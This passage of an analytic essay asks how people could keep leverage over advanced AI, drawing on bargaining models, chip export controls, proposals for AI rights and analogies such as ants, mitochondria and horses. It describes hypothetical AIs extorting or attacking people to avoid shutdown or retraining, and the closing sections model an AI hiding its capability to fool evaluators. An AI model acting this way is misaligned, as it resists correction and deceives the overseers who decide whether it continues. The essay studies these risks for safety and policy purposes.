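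He has two reasons to think this won't happen. Chip factories are so expensive that energy may never be the main limit on computing, and governments would probably not let AI use up what people need to live. When he reposted the essay two years later, he recommended laws that limit the land and energy data centres can use. But these laws would protect people only if AI obeyed them or someone could enforce them. His argument also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and one of his worries is that an AI could successfully demand its own means of production.

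Mohseni adds that people can be useful to the AI and still receive too little for their help. If θ is 0.95, the AI would give them at most 5 per cent of the resources. They would be worse off than before AI if they needed 20 per cent to live as well as they did then, but better off if growth had reduced that share to 4 per cent.

### Trading with ants

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher on AI risk, thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do many things worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks or staying out of our houses. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5. People sometimes dismiss the hope of trading with advanced AI by comparing us to ants, but an AI could talk to us, so that obstacle wouldn't exist.

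Grace is right that being much weaker doesn't make trade impossible. But even an obedient colony of ants would lose its cleaning job to a robot that did it for less. We could still pay the ants to stay out of the kitchen, but only if that cost less than keeping them out by force. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do, and that people would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She expects people might have some niche uses for a while before then.

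### Being left alone

An AI that doesn't need people may leave them alone. In a comment on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) compares people's future position to that of hunter-gatherers today. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, anyone who hated their policies might have a reason to fight them. Because hunter-gatherers don't have that power, they are rarely in anyone's way. He argues that as people lose influence, AIs will be able to harm them more easily but will have less reason to.

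This is a good reply to the claim that an independent AI must attack. Mohseni agrees that people would keep their baseline if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they have. But hunter-gatherers once lived on most of the world's habitable land, and farmers and herders took nearly all of it, usually because they wanted the land. Barnett recognises a similar problem with wild animals, which people kill by clearing forests even without ill will, but he doubts that AIs would treat people this way.

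A critic replied to Barnett that AIs could get what they wanted by threatening people. People would pay to avoid a war, but as they grew weaker the terms would get worse, until the best offer was a painless death. Barnett answered that extortion might happen, but that AIs would create so much wealth that people would still be no worse off than if AI had never existed. He expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement. But more total wealth does not guarantee more for everyone. The shopkeeper's town could be booming while the gang took all of her share. So Barnett needs to explain why AIs would share some of the new wealth with people who had nothing to offer them.

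Even if he is right, people would have about as much control over AI as hunter-gatherers have over the world's governments.

### Mitochondria and horses

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its energy, show what can happen to a weaker partner over a very long time. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Many organisms that live without much oxygen no longer use them for energy but still keep reduced versions. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* reports that the only thing all the versions studied by then helped to make was iron–sulphur clusters, which many proteins need to work.

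*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, has no mitochondria. *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria* reports that a search of its genome found no trace of mitochondrial proteins. The organism makes its iron–sulphur clusters with genes that came from bacteria. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* concludes that it probably acquired these genes before it lost its mitochondria, because its closest relative has both the genes and a reduced mitochondrion.

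The weaker partner disappeared after the stronger one acquired a substitute, as Mohseni's model would suggest. But this need not happen quickly. The relative also has the substitute genes, yet it has kept its reduced mitochondrion, probably because that still helps to process an amino acid. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* suggests that losing this function was the last step before the mitochondrion disappeared. People might similarly stay useful to an AI as electricians long after it had stopped needing them as programmers. The same research found no mitochondria in several related species. It dates the loss to at least 100 million years ago, and the group has thrived since.

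Biologists know of no other complex organisms that have lost their mitochondria completely, so dependence can last for a very long time. But AI companies are deliberately looking for substitutes for human labour, whereas evolution finds substitutes by chance. Mitochondria have also lasted without being in charge. Most of their genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, which gave the cell control over them.

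American horses were replaced much faster, within a few decades of the tractor's arrival. They still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and Smith points out that food was getting cheaper. But they also needed stables on expensive city land and people to look after them, and owners could make more money by using that land and labour for something else.

The comparison with people is far from exact, because horses never owned land, voted or designed the tractor. People also have laws, weapons and some time to prepare, all of which could raise γ or α before θ gets close to 1.

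The United States now has six or seven million horses, about twice as many as in 1960. Most of them do little work that a machine couldn't do better. Their owners keep them mainly for riding, racing and company, and decide where they live, whether they breed and when to put them down.

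## Can human leverage be kept on purpose?

Horses had no say when tractors replaced them. People are better placed, because they still make the chips, run the power grid and can refuse to build the next AI system. They could try to keep control of something AI needs. They could also make peaceful trade too valuable for an AI to give up, or insist on binding terms before it becomes strong enough to refuse them.

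### Holding a bottleneck

The simplest plan is to control an input that AI cannot get elsewhere and to withhold it if the AI misbehaves. Advanced chips are the best candidate, because few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the policy keeps changing. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December the president said that Nvidia could sell China a stronger chip, the H200, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026. Smugglers also evade the controls. In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

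Governments have done less to gain leverage over AI through electricity or through permission to run a model. A Texas law passed in June 2025 makes large new electricity users, including data centres, install equipment that lets the grid cut them off in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, and most data centres have their own generators. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need a licence to train or run a model. China requires companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, a rule that affects what companies sell more than which models they run.

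Officials designed these controls to deal with rival countries, blackouts and careless companies. The chip controls show that a government can keep control of a bottleneck for years. But refusing to sell someone a chip is much easier than switching off one they already have.

An off-switch could help even if it were unreliable. In Mohseni's example, people need a fifth of resources, and a self-sufficient AI leaves them that share only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output in a conflict. If a switch worked half the time and destroyed 60 per cent of the AI's output when it did, the AI would lose 30 per cent on average, which is enough.

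Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a related threat, a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI defeated humanity. They think people could live without those chips more easily than an AI could, since most ordinary computing uses other chips. However, an AI with a large stock of chips could run for years without new ones, a false alarm would do enormous damage, and the system would have to survive an AI that was looking for it.

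### Who benefits from the bottleneck

Even a secure bottleneck may do little for most people. Mohseni shows (Proposition 8) that if an AI needs some input but can buy it from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input.

Suppose an AI needs a site that is worth 100 to it, and two towns could each provide one. Each town would have 20 if the AI went elsewhere, and needs 60 to be as well off as before AI. If one town asks for 90, the other can ask for 89, and each has a reason to keep undercutting the other until the price reaches 20. The winning town then ends up no better off than the loser. If the towns negotiated together, they could ask for almost 100.

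The benefit therefore goes to whoever controls something that nobody else can supply. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a twentieth of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence passes 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for people. At an independence of only 0.5, everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 to be better off than before. Much of this gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that everyone else bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. If they had the controlling group's figures for both, they would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5.

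The example is more a warning about who would control AI than a reason to think that nobody would. A government that held the only supply of chips might keep firm control of AI and use it to ignore its citizens. The citizens would then depend on the government's goodwill instead of the AI's.

### Making trade worth more than conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want to change what an AI would gain by fighting. Under present law an AI is property, so its owner may delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the owner's. An AI that expects this has little to lose, and threatening to punish it adds almost nothing. They represent the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, using invented payoffs:

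| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

"Attack" includes a company shutting down or retraining its AI. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although both would have got 3,000 by holding back.

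Salib and Goldstein think a law against deleting AIs would be too fragile to solve this. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5,000, and people let an obedient AI keep 1,500 of that and take 3,500 for themselves. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and people do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also be tempted to repeal the law whenever it became burdensome.

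A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, since the winner could destroy the courts that would enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got from a successful attack.

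For this to work, an AI would need the right to make contracts, to own what it earns and to sue anyone who harms it. Companies already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to privacy, or a right to copy or improve themselves freely, because these could make AIs more dangerous. They also point out that an AI with property can be fined, which would make it possible to punish an AI in proportion to what it did.

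There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But Hindu and Muslim merchants stayed useful to each other for centuries, and people may not be useful to AI for that long.

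The figure of 1,667 trades also leaves out an AI's preference for having things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the preference is weak. If an AI values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 to it, which is less than it would gain by attacking. With these payoffs, trading is better than attacking only if the drop is less than 0.06 per cent per trade. For an AI that trades once a day, that limit is a discount of about 20 per cent a year. For one that trades once a month, it is below 1 per cent a year.

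The prospect of replacing people has the same effect as impatience. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each day that robots would take over everything the AI buys from people, future trade would again be worth only 3,000, even to a perfectly patient AI. The payoffs are invented, so these limits aren't predictions, but they show that peace depends on how much trade is still to come, not on past trade.

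### Too weak, too strong and in between

Salib and Goldstein limit their case to moderately powerful AIs, whose abilities are very roughly human. A weaker system has no chance of winning a fight because people can switch it off. A far stronger one might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first candidates for rights are that strong.

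They think the middle range could be wide and last a long time, partly because comparative advantage might keep people useful. Like Noah Smith, they make an exception for an AI that is short of something people also need, such as energy.

Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI become very powerful. It could spend its earnings on research, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and penalise it heavily. They also argue that without rights the conflict would start at once, so granting them can only delay it. But this assumes that the prisoner's dilemma fits the situation. If an AI without rights would have been peaceful anyway, giving it money and legal protection could create a danger.

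Mohseni replies that such rights support trade only while an AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and that its gains from trading with people disappear as it stops needing them. Mohseni thinks any law that still bound the AI after that would have to be enforced either by another AI, which would have to care about people, or by a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. The two sides agree about the extreme case and disagree mainly about how soon it will arrive. Rights might make the intervening years safer, which would help a good deal if people used the time to solve alignment.

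Some experts worry that rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that a shutdown procedure would be at least as safe and practical if AIs had rights, because courts already settle conflicts between human rights. That may answer the legal worry, but a court order is useful only if someone can carry it out. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs a permanent right to own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. AIs would then own the bottleneck that other proposals try to keep under human control.

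### Owners with nothing to sell

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, thinks property rights could protect people even if AI had no use for their work. People would live on income from their land, shares and other property.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. They could amend the constitution to allow it and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and stop investing. Similarly, AIs that robbed people would undermine a system they relied on.

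In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, objects that AIs could rob only people who produced nothing, which wouldn't have to alarm anyone who still did useful work. Assadi answers that most AIs will become obsolete too. An older model with savings would have reason not to establish a rule that the strong may rob the useless, because newer models could soon apply it to that model.

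This answer works only if AIs expect others to group them with people. History suggests that a society can rob outsiders while protecting its own members' property. In 1832 Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery, and the winners could buy, sell and inherit that land with little fear that the state would take it from them next. Assadi's own example of a disastrous seizure is Soviet Russia after 1917, which took farms and factories from people whose work the country needed. Output collapsed partly because those people had less reason to produce. Taking property from people who produced nothing would not reduce output in this way.

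### Getting terms while people can still refuse

A third approach is to settle the terms now and make them binding, but a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and James Fearon and Robert Powell have used it to explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between people and an AI would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. Suppose that the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect 72 per cent from a war, and people only 8. The AI may promise today to keep the even split, but next year it will gain by breaking that promise. People who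 foresee this may choose to fight now for an expected 40 per cent rather than wait and perhaps get 8. Both sides would do better if the AI could make its promise binding.

Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this trap because it makes both sides richer. Trade does give both sides more to lose, but it doesn't stop the stronger side from demanding a larger share later.

In Mohseni's version, people can stop AI from advancing to the next stage, so they don't have to start a war. Under his Proposition 5, they halt if the deal they would get after the AI becomes more capable is worse than what they have now. The more independence and bargaining power the AI will have, the more likely they are to halt. Sometimes they halt even though both sides could have gained by going on. This never happens if the AI can commit itself to a later share.

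Mohseni works through an example in which the AI becomes 50 times more capable. He varies its later independence and bargaining power over a grid of possible values and counts the cases where people halt although both sides could have gained:

| Alignment of the AI | Cases where halting wastes a gain for both sides |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

A moderately aligned AI makes the problem worse than one that doesn't care at all, because it treats people so well at first that they have more to lose by letting it grow. The percentages depend on the values Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a halt is in reality.

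Nobody has yet built a mechanism that could bind an AI in this way. Candidates include chips that stop working unless people regularly renew their permission, and an international agreement that lets inspectors enter data centres. Any such mechanism would have to hold against an AI that might later be cleverer than the mechanism's designers. Its terms would also depend on which side is stronger when the two agree on them, so Mohseni advises building it while people can still halt the transition.

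Robert Moses's bond contracts preserved his leverage for decades, then failed when the bondholders' trustee would not enforce them. Terms that bind an AI would also need an enforcer that stayed both willing and strong enough to act.

A more immediate weakness of the threat to halt is that one company or country can stop while others continue. Mohseni's model leaves this out because it treats people as a single party. A developer that halts alone loses its place in the market and gains little safety.

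### How leverage wears away

Using leverage encourages the other side to escape it, as Emerson's account of unequal relations predicts. In 2010, shipments of rare earths from China to Japan stopped for about two months during a dispute over islands. These metals are essential for many magnets and electronics, and Japan bought about 90 per cent of its supply from China. Japan then invested in an Australian mining company and found ways to use less, and China's share fell to about 60 per cent over roughly the next decade. American chip controls have given China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. Both examples show that finding substitutes can take many years, even for a rich country trying hard.

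AI systems could escape human control without planning to. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that spread or die out according to how well they reproduce. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can stop them all, even when there are thousands. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. If people restart the helpful systems first after a failure, being helpful works like insurance, and systems that devote some of their resources to helping people can outgrow those that devote none.

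This protection depends on AIs needing people to restart them, so it disappears once systems can restore themselves well enough. It can also disappear without any improvement in technology, because a growing AI population leaves less human help for each system. If the number of systems grows tenfold and the number of technicians stays the same, each system can expect a tenth as much help and has less reason to earn it.

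People may also stop rewarding the right systems. Finding out which AIs are helpful takes work, but everyone benefits when there are more helpful ones. Lo and Zhao find that people who leave this work to others do better than those who do it, so the practice can die out. They also find that alignment produced by restrictions can fade after the restrictions end, unless something continues to reward it.

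Companies face a similar temptation to remove people from their own operations. Suppose ten companies each employ staff to approve large purchases by their AI agents. Each company's staff cost it $10 million a year and, by making a disaster less likely, benefit all ten companies by $3 million each. If all ten keep their staff, each is $20 million better off than if none do. But a company that dismisses its own staff saves $10 million and loses only $3 million. If they all reason this way, all ten dismiss their staff, even though every company wanted the group to keep them. A law could require all ten to keep their staff, but companies in other countries would still have an advantage.

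A rule that halts AI when it becomes too capable also rewards an AI for seeming weak. In Mohseni's Proposition 6, people halt any AI they know to be highly capable but let one continue if it appears less capable. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to a highly capable AI, hiding its ability subtracts 10 whether or not it is caught, and evaluators detect the deception 60 per cent of the time. Hiding then gains the AI 30 on average (40 per cent of 100, minus 10), while an honest AI is halted and gains nothing. Evaluators would have to catch 90 per cent of attempts for honesty to do as well as hiding.

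An aligned AI has the same reason to hide its capability, because it can't help anyone after people halt it. In this model every highly capable AI hides, so catching one doesn't show that it is misaligned, and an AI that tests as weak may be highly capable. The result holds only if highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because if they were common, people would have good reason to halt even the systems that looked weak.

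Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone, and recommends also monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI uses still requires people. An AI might fail a capability test on purpose, but it would have more trouble hiding a chip factory that no longer needed staff.
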